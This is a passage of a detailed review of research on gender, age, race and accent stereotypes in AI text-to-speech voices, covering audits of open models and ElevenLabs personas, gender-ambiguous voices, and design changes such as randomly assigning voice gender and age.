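These models use a text encoder to convert a style prompt into numbers. Developers usually take the encoder from a language model already trained on ordinary text, so it may contain stereotypes from that text. PromptTTS++ uses BERT as its encoder, VoxInstruct uses mT5, and Parler-TTS uses Flan-T5.

Chen and colleagues measured how close each encoder places a word to female words, such as "woman", compared with male ones. A positive score means closer to the female words. BERT fits the theory, scoring +1.67 for careers that lean female in the audio and −1.71 for those that lean male. It also places high status far closer to the male words (−5.06) than it places low status (−0.60). PromptTTS++ also has the most extreme voices.

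The other two encoders do not show this pattern. Flan-T5 scores the careers that lean female at +1.65 and those that lean male at +4.16, so it places the "male" careers closer to women. mT5 gives both groups slightly positive scores. Chen and colleagues write that the encoder results "confirm" that the bias comes from text, but only one of the three encoders supports this for careers. PromptTTS++ also differs from the other speech models in its size, its training data and the way it generates sound. A convincing test would be to train the same speech model twice with different encoders and compare the voices.

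Training data is the other possible cause. The descriptions in PromptTTS++'s data apply the word "expressive" to male speakers 15% more often than to female ones, which might teach the model to associate the word with men. But PromptTTS++ gave "expressive" a female voice 25% of the time, the highest share of the five personality words whose results Chen and colleagues list individually. Many of the words that produced skewed voices never appear in those descriptions, so the model can't have learned their gender associations directly from them.

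Kuan and Lee's results also make it unlikely that the share of women's voices in the training data alone sets a model's default. The four versions of Parler-TTS have very different defaults, although women recorded about the same share of the training hours for each.

The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper also says that "generic diversity prompting" can't override the bias, but the paper reports no experiment with such prompts. The relevant evidence comes from Kuan and Lee, and it covers only Parler-TTS. Chen and colleagues also suggest that adding context, such as a person's status, could reduce bias. Their results show that this can change a voice's gender, but it is a questionable remedy, because describing a nurse as "high-status" produces a male voice by invoking a second stereotype.

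### Bark

Puhach and colleagues tested Bark, which chooses a speaker from the script alone, on the 26 professions and on 60 words with gendered connotations, such as "gallant" and "tutu". They found no systematic bias.

Stereotypically male and female professions both got female voices about 60% of the time. Nine professions passed the researchers' threshold for a gender preference, about as many as would pass if a fair coin decided the gender of each voice. Eight of the nine leaned female. A coin that landed on "female" 60% of the time would fit this pattern better, producing about ten female-leaning professions and one or two male-leaning ones. Chance, combined with the overall lean toward female voices, could therefore explain most of the apparent preferences.

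A few of these leanings may be real. Six of the eight professions that leaned female did so again in a second run, whereas the 60% coin would have repeated about three. The six were analyst, CEO, cook, hairdresser, librarian and teacher, and half of them go against the stereotype used in the test. "Mechanic" leaned male both times.

The gendered words had a clearer effect. Bark used a female voice for 65% of the clips with feminine words and 50% of those with masculine ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Ten words leaned toward the same gender in both runs, including "guy" and "macho" (male) and "corset", "seashell", "fussy", "prissy" and even "handsome" (female). The researchers point out that a matching voice is hardly a bias for "guy" and "housewife", which state a gender, but that "fussy" and "prissy" are insults that state no gender.

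The design of the profession test made a null result likely. Puhach and colleagues adapted sentences that pair a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, such as "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer". If Bark associates both words with a gender, the two associations will partly cancel out. The test was also small, with roughly 130 clips on each side, so it had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference between male and female professions only if the difference was about 17 percentage points or more. It would easily have detected a gap as large as Parler's between nurses and fishermen, but it could have missed a moderate bias.

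### Why the audits disagree

The biggest difference is probably where the cue appears. A style prompt like "Act like a nurse" describes the speaker, so a model that associates nurses with women can apply that association directly when it generates a voice. Bark received only words to speak, which mentioned a job but could be said by someone of any gender. The two kinds of audit therefore test for different behaviors, and a product can show one but not the other.

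Wording matters even when the model and the job stay the same. Kuan and Lee tested electricians in the Large and Mini sizes of Parler-TTS, and so did Chen and colleagues, apparently in the same versions.

| Female voices for "electrician" | Kuan and Lee | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parler Large | 63% | 86% |
| Parler Mini | 89% | 63% |

A developer who wanted a more balanced gender split for electricians would pick the large model based on one audit and the small model based on the other. The two audits used different templates and spoken sentences. But for midwives, all four figures are between 97% and 99%. Strong stereotypes seem to hold when the wording changes, while results for jobs with less extreme figures may not.

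The audits also used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared results with an equal split between male and female voices, while Kuan and Lee compared them with the model's own default. Large v1 gave plumbers a female voice 53% of the time, which is close to perfect by the first baseline but a significant male bias by the second. So Chen and colleagues can describe a Parler model that makes almost everybody female, while Kuan and Lee describe one that follows stereotypes in both directions, and both can be right about the same recordings.

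### Age, variety and other sounds

Gender bias also appears in models that generate other kinds of audio. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Text-to-Audio Generation Models*, Mohsin, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested AudioGen, AudioLDM and Stable Audio, which generate audio from a written description. They found that the models often showed gender bias, which often matched existing stereotypes.

In *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) came closest to an audit of age. They asked five systems for the voice of a child, teenager, adult or elderly person, and ten American listeners judged the results. The systems included OpenAI's commercial gpt-4o-mini-tts, PromptTTS++ and two versions of Parler-TTS. Listeners judged gpt-4o-mini-tts's "elderly" voices to be adult in 163 of 180 judgements and elderly in 5. They judged its "child" voices to be a child in 7 of 180. The best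 system overall produced the requested age 29% of the time, little better than guessing among four ages.

The listeners also made mistakes, giving the correct age group for only 59% of check recordings whose answer was known, but that can't explain 163 out of 180. If these systems can rarely sound old when asked directly, they probably won't sound old when a prompt only implies it, as "Act like a retired engineer" does. An audit that found no age stereotype in them would then be another test that the model could hardly have failed.

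*Beyond Controllability* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, November 2026), the newest audit, tested seven open systems, including recent ones such as Qwen3-TTS Voice Design, MOSS-VoiceGenerator and VoxCPM2 and older ones such as Parler-TTS. The researchers asked each system for the same broad kind of voice 3,000 times and measured how much the speakers differed. Their main measure, the Vendi score, can be read as roughly the number of clearly distinct voices in a set. It is 1 if every clip has the same voice and rises as the voices become more varied.

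Six of the seven systems gave the requested gender at least 88% of the time, so an audit of whether they follow instructions would find few problems. But in five of the seven, the female voices were much less varied than the male ones. Qwen3-TTS, for example, scored 16.6 on variety for female voices and 28.1 for male ones. The researchers treat any such gap as a bias, which assumes that their software distinguishes between women's voices as well as it does between men's. If it doesn't, part of the gap comes from the measurement, though that would not explain why two systems don't have the gap.

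If a system gives most nurses a female voice and has fewer female voices to offer, its nurses could also sound more alike than its engineers. A game with 50 nurses might repeat a few voices many times. Nobody seems to have measured this. The audit requested voices by gender, age, accent and emotion, but not by job.

Requests for old voices still often failed. Four of the seven systems produced a recognisably elderly voice less often than if they had picked one of the four age groups at random. This time a classifier, rather than listeners, judged the voices.

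### Breathy and creaky voices

Pitch and gender labels leave out much of what makes a voice distinctive, including voice quality, the way the vocal folds vibrate. In a breathy voice, the folds let extra air through, and in a creaky voice, they vibrate slowly and irregularly. An ordinary voice, neither breathy nor creaky, is called modal. Earlier research linked creaky voice, especially in women, to lower ratings of competence and employability, and breathy voice to higher ratings of attractiveness. A model that changed these qualities differently for women and men would be reproducing a stereotype that a gender classifier can't detect.

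*Speak Your Mind* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2025) tested this with speech continuation, in which a model takes a few seconds of speech and generates what the speaker says next. The researchers made breathy, creaky and partly creaky versions of synthetic recordings of female and male voices. They compared the voice in each recording with the voice in the continuation.

The continuations drifted back towards a modal voice, and the change was larger for women. The women sounded slightly creakier than the men in the original recordings but less creaky in the continuations. The researchers conclude that the models suppress both breathy and creaky qualities more in female voices. The evidence is stronger for creak, because the women's continuations were breathier than the men's on some measures. Less creak and more breath would bring the voices closer to how people expect a woman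 to sound.

The finding rests on few models. SpeechGPT answered every recording in the same female voice, and SpiritLM's base version answered every one in the same male voice. Another version of SpiritLM used a female-sounding voice that adapted somewhat to the speaker. Only VAE-GSLM reproduced distinct speakers, and it produced a continuation just 53% of the time.

VAE-GSLM was also the only model whose choice of words depended on the speaker's gender. A language model rated how capable and decisive the speaker seemed from transcripts of the continuations, with no information about who had spoken, and its scores differed between women's and men's voices. Breathiness and creakiness had no significant effect on the words. The researchers suspect that this kind of bias appears only once a model is good enough to copy a voice. If so, newer models would be more likely to show it, but this is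 still a guess because only one model in the comparison was that good.

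## What did listeners hear in the voices of a commercial platform?

Listeners mostly heard white men with American or British accents, even when the prompts asked only for qualities such as competence or friendliness. The evidence comes from two 2026 studies of ElevenLabs voices, both involving Alice Ross of the University of Edinburgh. In one, the company's software made 30 voices from prompts that gave no gender, and listeners judged 26 to be men's. In the other, 120 people heard ready-made voices, some advertised as "flirty". They used more submissive and sexual words for the female voices and more dominant words for the male ones. Each study covers few voices from one company, which has since released a newer model.

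### Thirty voices from ten adjectives

In *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross and colleagues used listeners instead of a classifier to judge the gender, age, race and accent of AI voices. They made the voices with Voice Design, an ElevenLabs tool that creates a new voice from a written description. Each prompt was "a voice that sounds" followed by one adjective. Five of the adjectives suggest status, and five suggest what linguists call solidarity, roughly how likeable a speaker seems.

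The researchers ran each prompt three times, and each voice read a neutral scientific fact. They then cut the recordings to two or three words, about a second each, so that the content would matter little and people could judge many voices without tiring. Sixty native English speakers living in the US or Canada heard ten voices each, or 20 listeners per voice.

| | Status prompts | Solidarity prompts |
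|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | competent, confident, educated, intelligent, professional | considerate, friendly, kind, polite, warm |
| Voices that listeners mostly judged to be men's | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Voices that listeners mostly placed in the UK | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Most common age judgement | 35–44 | 25–34 |

All three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice sounded like women. Ross and colleagues connect this with benevolent sexism, which includes flattering beliefs about women, such as that they are naturally nicer.

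The result for "kind" is better supported than the difference between the two sets. If the four female voices were distributed at random among the 30, three of them would share an adjective only about 1% of the time, and all four would fall in the solidarity set about 5% of the time, which is borderline. Ross and colleagues report a significant difference between the sets, but without "kind" the solidarity set would have one female voice of 12 and the other set none of 15.

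The researchers set the age result aside because the answers were very similar for all but a few voices. Some of the gap may also come from the four high-pitched voices in the solidarity set, if listeners thought the speakers were younger.

It is less clear why the other 26 voices sounded male. The researchers didn't test a prompt without an adjective, so there is no neutral baseline. They suggest that the model may associate these positive traits with men, or that its training data may contain so many men that most prompts produce a male voice. Testing a negative trait, with a prompt such as "a voice that sounds careless", would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that defaults to men would produce a male voice for that prompt too.

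The scientific facts may have mattered as well. According to *Voice Design*, ElevenLabs' guide to the tool, the text a new voice reads affects its tone and delivery. A model that associates science with male narrators could have been responding to the facts more than to the adjective. The guide also advises users to state a gender and an age. It says short prompts can work for a "more neutral" voice and gives the example "A calm male narrator".

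### How a sound comes to suggest a kind of person

Ross and colleagues build on the idea of indexicality, the process by which a way of speaking comes to signal a social group. In American English, for example, the t in "water" is usually a quick tap that sounds like a d. Many British speakers, and some Americans when they speak carefully, pronounce a full t with a puff of air. People who notice this may start to hear a full t as British, educated or fussy. These meanings aren't built into the sound, and different listeners can interpret it differently.

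Ross, Hall-Lew and colleagues, in *Kind is the Opposite of Competent*, measured the full recordings of the same 30 voices. Where a sentence contained this kind of t, the competent and confident voices pronounced it in full, while the kind and warm voices tapped it. The competent voices were also low and fast. The kind voices were very high, and two of them were among the slowest. The researchers tentatively compare this style to the way adults talk to small children. Listeners took only the four very high voices for women, and the other 26 had roughly the average pitch of English-speaking men.

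In human speech, indexicality usually involves both speaker and listener. The speaker may use a sound to show that they belong to a group, and the listener uses it to place the speaker. A synthetic voice has no speaker with an identity to express, so the listener infers one from cues that the model reproduces. In the experiment, listeners judged whether a voice sounded like a man or a woman, but not whether it sounded kind or competent. The results therefore show that the software follows a stereotype, but not whether its voices lead listeners to apply one.

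### Race, accent and gender together

For 28 of the 30 voices, more than half of listeners thought the speaker was white, and for the other two more than 40% did. They mostly placed 18 voices in the US and nine in the UK, and disagreed about the remaining three. All three "educated" voices and all three "polite" ones sounded British. If the nine British-sounding voices had been assigned to adjectives at random, the chance of two adjectives having only British-sounding voices would have been less than 1%.

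All four female voices sounded white and American or British. Only six voices sounded non-white to more than five listeners, and all six sounded male. So the software produced no voice that many listeners heard as a non-white woman. But with only four female voices, this could easily be chance. Even if race and gender had been unrelated in the output, there would have been about a 39% chance that none of the six sounded female.

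Five of those six voices came from the status prompts. Ross and colleagues suggest that the model may reflect a view of some minority speakers as "intelligent" and "confident" when they talk about science, and they call for more research. Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided towards the status prompts about 8% of the time, so the evidence for their suggestion is weak.

The listeners' backgrounds may also have influenced these judgements. All had grown up in the US or Canada and 43 of the 60 were white, so some may have assumed that a voice with no obvious sign of race was white. Ross and colleagues cite research in which non-Black listeners failed to recognise a synthetic African American voice as Black because it didn't match the stereotype they expected. One second of speech also gives few clues to an accent, and some listeners described what they heard as "none", "fluent"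 or "outdoorsy".

### How labels can feed back into voices

On an earlier poster, Ross, Markl and colleagues drew a loop to show how a label such as "professional" can reinforce itself:

1. Someone thinks that a certain person's voice sounds very professional.
2. That person's recordings go into a speech dataset with the label "professional".
3. A user asks the system for a professional-sounding voice.
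4. The output sounds like the original speaker, and the user puts it to work in a professional setting.

People then hear that kind of voice in one more professional setting, which may make them more likely to call the next such voice professional. The researchers say this is good news for the original speaker but not for people who sound very different.

The loop can preserve a bias without making it worse. If men recorded 70% of the clips labelled "professional" and a model copied this proportion, its professional voices would stay 70% male however often the loop repeated. The bias grows only if some step exaggerates it, for example if the model always produces the most typical voice. All 15 status voices sounded male, which could result from exaggeration or from training data with very few women.

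People write labels of this kind for ElevenLabs. The summary of Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs' Mati Staniszewski*, an investor's interview with the company's chief executive, mentions voice coaches who labelled the emotional content of recordings. The company also runs a marketplace of voices cloned from real people. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice Library*, whoever publishes a voice there sets its labels for gender, age, accent, tone and use, and staff review the submission. Publishers earn money when others use their voices, so they have a reason to choose words that buyers search for. The guide's sample names include "Serena - Calm, Friendly, Warm" and "Jasper - Deep, Encouraging, Serious", and it recommends Serena's soft, breathy voice for "empathetic customer service".

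It isn't clear whether these marketplace labels influence what Voice Design produces. In January 2025, an ElevenLabs guide still listed Voice Design voices as a category in the marketplace, so a voice the software generated as "professional" could be sold beside human ones. The company has since closed that route by letting users publish only clones of human voices.

### Flirty voices reading about rainbows

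In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied ready-made personas from the ElevenLabs website. Six came from the categories "flirt", "flirty" and "temptress", one female and one male voice from each, with names like The Parisian Temptress and The Velvet Rogue. Another four, such as The Tech Expert and The Documentary Narrator, came from informative categories.

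Listeners who call a flirty voice "seductive" when it reads a flirty line may be reacting to the voice or to the line. To separate the two, the researchers had the six flirty voices read both the company's own flirty script and parts of the Rainbow Passage, a neutral text about rainbows. Any sexual quality listeners heard in the neutral text would have to come from the voice. After each clip, listeners picked the three most suitable words from a list of 36, five of which counted as sexual: "exotic", "flirty", "intimate", "seductive" and "sensual".

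| Share of chosen words that were sexual | Female voices | Male voices |
|---|---|---|
| Flirty voice, flirty script | 57% | 46% |
| Flirty voice, Rainbow Passage | 36% | 18% |

Someone who picked words at random would choose a sexual one 14% of the time. Without the flirty script, listeners chose sexual words for the male voices at close to that rate, but about a third of the words they chose for the female voices were still sexual. Listeners described two of the three male voices with words like "seductive" and "creepy" when the script was flirty, and "confident" and "serious" when it wasn't. They described two of the three female voices as "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" whatever the script.

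The informative voices never read the flirty script, so we can't tell whether an ordinary woman's voice would also have sounded more sexual than an ordinary man's with the same lines. Everyone heard all the clips in random order, so some people heard a voice flirt before it read the Rainbow Passage. If they remembered the flirting, that could have raised the shares for that passage. With only three flirty voices of each gender, one unusual voice could shift the averages noticeably.

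### What the prompts asked for

ElevenLabs publishes the style prompt behind each persona. Ross and colleagues found the word "breathy" in all three female prompts and suggest that breathiness and sighs made the female voices sound sexual regardless of the text. The male prompts include descriptions such as "smooth" and "like aged whiskey".

The researchers also measured the voices' speed and pitch. The flirty voices of both genders were slow, at 2.4 syllables a second against 3.8 for the informative ones. The flirty male voices averaged 70 Hz, which is below the typical male range and about eight semitones lower than the informative male voices at 111 Hz. The flirty female voices averaged 205 Hz, only about half a semitone below the informative ones at 211 Hz. The male voices had the more exaggerated pitch, but a very low male voice reading about rainbows apparently sounds serious rather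 than flirty.

Accent is also part of the flirtatious style. Three of the six flirty prompts specify a French or "Mediterranean" accent, while the informative ones specify American accents. The prompt for The Parisian Temptress, on ElevenLabs' *flirt AI voice generator* page, describes a slight French accent that adds "an exotic allure". Several listeners found the accents fake or inconsistent, and one listener thought a voice prompted with a "slight French accent" sounded Irish.

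Across all the clips, listeners chose submissive words more often for female voices and dominant words more often for male ones. The prompts for the female voices did not specify submissiveness. The Parisian Temptress is "confident", and so is The Sophisticated Charmer in the prompt that ElevenLabs shows for it. On ElevenLabs' *Temptress AI Voices* page, The Midnight Enchantress has "an air of mystery and confidence". Either the model followed a stereotype and turned "confident woman" into something less assertive, or a breathy woman's voice triggered a stereotype and listeners heard it as submissive. The experiment can't show which happened.

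The word lists may also have inflated the gap. "Awkward" and "anxious" count as submissive, but a listener might call a voice awkward because the acting is bad. Some comments on the female voices criticized the acting, including one that called a voice "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". "Confident" counts as both positive and dominant, so each time listeners chose it for a male voice, it raised the male scores on both measures.

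### Who was listening

Ross and colleagues sorted the listeners by gender and attraction, because earlier research often left out people who aren't heterosexual. The groups were 40 women attracted to women (some also to men), 21 women attracted only to men, 34 men attracted to men (some also to women) and 25 men attracted only to women.

When the flirty voices read the flirty script, men attracted to women were more likely than other listeners to choose sexual words for the female voices and less likely to choose negative ones. They also chose positive words more often for the male voices. The researchers tested five kinds of word for two genders of voice, so a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The results for negative words (0.0009) and positive words (0.0017) meet that threshold, but the result for sexual words (0.0088) does not. If the pattern holds,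 a company that tested its flirty voices mainly on men attracted to women would hear fewer complaints than it would from other customers.

Fifty-two people wrote optional comments. Ross and colleagues counted 143 of the 280 comments as negative. The negative share was similar for female and male voices, but the complaints differed. Listeners called female voices annoying, forced or uncomfortable to hear, and one woman wrote, "I hate that I've only marked women's voices as annoying!" Listeners called male voices dull or flat, and sometimes threatening or "predatory".

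### Equal numbers of women and men

The flirty pages used to be less balanced by gender. In August 2025, ElevenLabs' *Best free Sexy AI voices & AI voice generator* page offered three female voices and one male. The categories in the study now usually have two female and two male voices. Listeners still heard women and men portrayed differently, even with equal numbers of voices.

Some pages describe male and female voices in similar terms. ElevenLabs' *Submissive AI Voices* offers two female voices, The Timid Assistant and The Gracious Servant, and two male voices, The Devoted Helper and The Eager Pleaser. All four prompts describe someone anxious to please or serve. The researchers didn't test these voices, but they would make a useful comparison. If listeners still found the women more submissive than the men, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the wording of the prompts.

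*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a study of AI voices for people who use devices to speak, describes gender-neutral voices as virtually absent from current systems. ElevenLabs has a "Neutral" filter in its marketplace, but when Ross and colleagues first explored the categories, they came across only one gender-neutral persona, an androgynous and ageless being called The Abyssal Echo. Another persona with an "androgynous quality" is The Fae Prince, a male character described in his prompt as sounding "as if he's not quite human".

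### Other companies

ElevenLabs' results may not apply to its competitors. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) compared ElevenLabs' stock voices with those of Speechify, another voice company. They recruited 250 people whose accents matched the labels on the voices and asked them to identify each voice's accent from a list of five. The table gives the percentage who agreed with the company's label.

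| Accent on the label | ElevenLabs | Speechify |
|---|---|---|
| American | 100 | 98 |
| British | 82 | 90 |
| Australian | 0 | 81 |
| Indian | 12 | 67 |
| African | 10 | 78 |

Most listeners who disagreed with a voice's accent label thought the speaker was American or British. If ElevenLabs' voices rarely sounded Indian even when labeled Indian, it is unsurprising that prompts specifying no accent produced almost no Indian-sounding voices. The companies differ so much that we can learn little about one's accents from a listener study of the other. The voices date from 2024, and "African" is a crude category that covered only Nigerian voices at ElevenLabs.

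Michel and colleagues varied pitch as a rough stand-in for gender. Listeners rated low-pitched voices slightly worse for naturalness and intelligibility, by 0.28 points out of 5. So these listeners did not prefer masculine voices, at least on sound quality.

The researchers also played 26 people synthetic copies of their own voices. Some felt that Speechify had weakened their accent. A few who could imagine using a copy for work, such as in a presentation, saw its polished, less accented speech as something to aspire to. This resembles the first step of the labelling loop, because these speakers themselves treated a weaker accent as more professional.

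No one appears to have run Ross and colleagues' ten prompts on another company's system. The closest comparison is Chen and colleagues' test of personality words in open models. PromptTTS++ also produced mostly male voices, but VoxInstruct produced mostly female ones, so a mostly male result is not inevitable.

### The company's rules and its newer model

ElevenLabs does not seem to have responded publicly to either study. Its rules mainly concern how customers use voices. Its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires respect for others' rights, safety and dignity. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes an earlier ElevenLabs rule against sexual voice content that features real people without their consent. The marketplace also bans voices that sound like children. A persona like The Midnight Enchantress doesn't imitate a real person, so rules about consent don't obviously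 apply to it. ElevenLabs still had the "temptress" page online in December 2026.

The voices in these experiments came from ElevenLabs' v2 and v3 models. In September 2026 the company launched v4, which *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes as better at interpreting tone, emotion and character. Such a model might follow a request for a "confident" woman more closely, or it might be better at reproducing clichés about her. The company is also replacing its default voices, which expire on 31 December 2026 according to ElevenLabs' *Voices*.

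## Which design changes reduce stereotyped voice choices?

The most dependable change is to choose a voice's gender and age at random, so that the persona's job can't influence them, but this works only for personas that don't specify gender or age. Gender-ambiguous voices make listeners less likely to assign a gender, though listeners often like them less than ordinary voices. Removing the default voice, rotating voices and giving them neutral names are easy changes, but their effects are harder to judge.

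### Voices that are hard to place

The best-known gender-ambiguous voice is Q, which a group including Copenhagen Pride and the media company Vice released in 2019. Carpenter's *Project Q* describes how the team recorded six people who identified as male, female, transgender or nonbinary, then adjusted pitch, tone and formants. More than 4,600 people in Denmark, the UK and Venezuela rated successive versions. They preferred a single modulated human voice at 145 to 175 Hz. Half couldn't tell its gender, and the rest split evenly between male and female. All the raters defined themselves as nonbinary, so other listeners might have assigned the voice a gender more readily.

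Researchers have since used several methods to make voices sound less clearly male or female. The simplest is to shift the pitch of an existing voice. Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein (2021), in *Female by Default?*, lowered a female Google voice by three semitones, or about 16%. Lowering the pitch without changing the formants, which still suggest a short vocal tract, gives listeners conflicting cues. Torre and colleagues trained a speech model on many female and male speakers, averaged the numerical codes that represent those speakers, and used gender-recognition software to check that the resulting voice was hard to classify. Danielescu and colleagues recorded an actor with a mix of masculine and feminine speech habits, and revised the voice after surveying nonbinary and transgender people.

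A voice designed to be gender-ambiguous doesn't always sound that way. De Cet and colleagues tested six such voices with 180 British listeners, and only three stood out as ambiguous. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) found that listeners tended to hear Quinn, Siri's gender-neutral voice, as female, especially when they saw a woman's portrait at the same time. Sutton, in *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, argues that changing the voice achieves little if the rest of the assistant's design still suggests a gender.

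### Do listeners trust them?

In *Hearing Ambiguity*, De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) played the same six voices to 222 people in the UK, with equal numbers of women, men and nonbinary people, who rated the voices on seven-point scales. The table combines their ratings with the results of the earlier test.

| Voice | Pitch | Stood out as ambiguous | Trust | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 143 Hz | Yes | 3.72 | 4.46 |
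| Can_1 | 138 Hz | Yes | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Can_2 | 158 Hz | Yes | 4.26 | 3.66 |
| Mini | 249 Hz | No | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| Blue | 174 Hz | No | 4.47 | 3.44 |
| Fable | 124 Hz | No | 5.34 | 2.13 |

Listeners liked Fable best by a wide margin, but it wasn't one of the three voices that people had heard as ambiguous. It also had the only British accent. Sam, the most balanced voice in the earlier test, did worst on both measures.

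Nonbinary listeners trusted the voices less than women and men did, which is awkward for designers who see ambiguous voices as a way to include them. But the difference was small. The listener's gender explained about 2% of the variation in trust, while the choice of voice explained 21%. The analysis also overstates the certainty of the group difference, because it treats the 1,332 sets of ratings as independent even though each person gave six.

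The paper contradicts itself on whether telling people that a voice is ambiguous helps. According to the abstract, this made nonbinary listeners more critical, but in the detailed comparisons, the nonbinary listeners who had not been told trusted the voices least and disliked them most. *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think* (De Cet, 2026) uses the abstract to suggest that the label "ambiguous" put nonbinary people off. That may be true, but the detailed results point the other way.

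Larger studies of general listeners also found drawbacks to gender-ambiguous voices. In five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults, Mohsenin and Munz (2024), in *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*, found that people rated products lower when an ambiguous voice described them than when a clearly male or female one did. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliarity and conclude that more exposure can overcome it. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022), listeners found male-sounding generated voices more natural than ambiguous ones. Flaws in the synthesis could explain part of that gap, but when Kuch and colleagues had 20 people rate human and synthetic voices, ambiguous versions of both seemed less human (reviewed by De Cet and colleagues).

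In another study in the review, 26 of 65 participants preferred a gender-ambiguous voice to a gendered one. Tolmeijer's experiment with 234 people found no significant difference in trust between ambiguous and gendered voices.

### Does ambiguity weaken stereotypes?

Gender-ambiguous voices seem to reduce how often people assign a gender to a machine. De Cet had 180 people listen to a robot describe its job and then draw the robot. The feminine voices led only to feminine drawings, the masculine voices only to masculine drawings, and the ambiguous voice mostly to neutral or mixed ones. In a follow-up, people built a robot from parts after hearing it speak. Those who heard the ambiguous voice used fewer gendered parts but still chose masculine torsos more often than people who heard the feminine voice.

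Assigning a gender to a voice is different from applying a stereotype to it, and the evidence on stereotypes is more mixed. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants* (2024), a study with 318 participants, listeners linked the female and male voices with stereotyped traits but not the nonbinary voice, even though they often heard it as slightly masculine. Tolmeijer's listeners didn't link the ambiguous voice with traits such as "delicate", but they didn't link the high-pitched female voice with them either, so there was little stereotyping for the ambiguous voice to reduce. Mooshammer and Etzrodt combined three voices with three kinds of topic and found only a mild loosening of gender roles. These findings all concern first impressions, and De Cet lists the effect of repeated use on stereotyping as a question for future work.

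### No default, a random default and neutral names

A company can ask each user to choose a voice instead of setting a default, as Apple has done with Siri in the US since 2021. *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes* (Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser, 2020) found no clear consensus on what the public wants from voice personas and suggested letting people configure their own.

Letting users choose a voice doesn't guarantee a balanced mix of voices. Danielescu and colleagues asked 1,010 people about a masculine, a feminine and a nonbinary voice. Men mostly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one, while nonbinary people leaned less strongly towards the nonbinary one. Between 23% and 36% had no preference. If people chose this way, the total would be fairly balanced, but many would hear only their own gender. In the 2019 Voicebot survey, by contrast, women preferred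 the synthetic female voice almost as strongly as men did. People with no preference may simply take the first voice on the list, which is a reason to shuffle the list.

Cerence (2020), a car-voice company, said companies resist offering several voices because each good voice takes a lot of work and brands want a recognisable voice. The first reason has weakened now that companies can generate hundreds of candidate voices from written descriptions, but the second still applies. Offering a choice of voices also doesn't help people who phone a customer-service line or listen to an audiobook, because someone else has already picked the voice.

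In those cases, software could pick a voice at random. Seymour and colleagues mention a suggestion that assistants choose a voice randomly or switch between voices. A random choice at setup would give about half of all households a female voice, but each household would still hear only one voice. Switching between conversations would let everyone hear both, but would make the assistant harder to recognise. Random assignment at setup would also let researchers compare households to test whether a voice's gender changes how people treat each other.

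Giving voices neutral names is a smaller step. According to Fast Company Middle East's *As AI voices become more human, will stereotypes follow?*, Google named the first ten voices of its Gemini assistant after celestial bodies, such as Orbit and Vega. Françoise Beaufays, a senior director of speech at Google, said that the settings "never make statements about gender". Labels matter, since people in the Munich–Dublin experiment exploited partners labelled female even when those partners had no voice. But users will probably still hear a voice such as Vega as male or female when they play a sample.

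An assistant's name can also affect people who don't use the device. After Amazon released its Echo speaker with the Alexa assistant in 2014, far fewer American parents named their daughters Alexa, partly to spare them a name associated with being ordered around. This is evidence that the assistant affected the name's popularity, but not that it changed how people see women.

If voices have neutral names and no gender or age labels, automated selection software can't choose by those labels directly, but it also can't balance its choices by gender and age. A company could hide the labels from users and keep listeners' judgments of each voice's gender and age in its own records.

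### Casting against type

A designer can also deliberately give an engineer a female voice and a nurse a male one, but this could lower ratings. In the invented ratings used earlier to explain clash effects, each voice scored 5.5 on the matching subject and 4.5 on the other, so always matching the stereotype gives an average of 5.5, random casting gives 5.0, and always casting against type gives 4.5.

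The drawbacks of avoiding stereotyped voices are uncertain. People learned worse from mismatched voices in the word-learning experiment, but female and male AI callers were about equally persuasive in the political calls. The drawbacks may also vary by country. In interviews for De Cet's master's thesis, Swedish participants disliked female voices for cleaning robots because they reinforce stereotypes, while Italian participants found female voices kinder and more pleasant in supporting roles.

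Another problem with always casting against type is that the job still determines the voice. If every nurse sounds male, a listener can predict the voice from the job as easily as before. Random casting avoids this, and the loss in the example is half as large.

### Drawing gender and age by lot

In automated selection, a few lines of ordinary code can cast voices at random before a language model sees the list. This is more dependable than asking a model for diversity, which often failed with Parler-TTS. Suppose a game studio needs voices for six engineers and six nurses. Listeners have sorted its voice catalogue into two genders and three age bands: 25 to 39, 40 to 54, and 55 to 70.

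1. The software checks each persona for a gender or age and keeps whatever the text states.
2. For each job, it makes a deck of six cards, one for each combination of gender and age band, and shuffles it.
3. It deals one card to each persona.
4. It picks a voice that matches the card, using criteria such as accent and clarity.

The six engineers then get three female and three male voices, one of each in every age band, and so do the nurses. A studio with nonbinary voices could add three more cards. A studio that wants to mirror the workforce could change the proportions, for example by putting 15 female cards in a deck of 100 for engineers.

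Assigning genders from a deck works better than tossing a coin for each character. With coin tosses, six engineers would all have the same gender about 3% of the time. In a game with 30 occupations and six characters in each, at least one occupation would have only one gender about 61% of the time.

As with the animal stories, the method is much less effective when personas state a gender. If a language model writes 100 engineers, of whom 80 are men, 5 are women and 15 have no stated gender, a balanced draw for those 15 will still result in only 12 or 13 female voices overall.

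The studio can fix this by moving the draw earlier. The language model first writes each persona without a gender, the software draws one, and a final step adds the pronouns. If the model knew the gender from the start, it might write a warmer personality for a woman. The draw should not override a gender that a novelist or client has chosen, because the voice would then be wrong.

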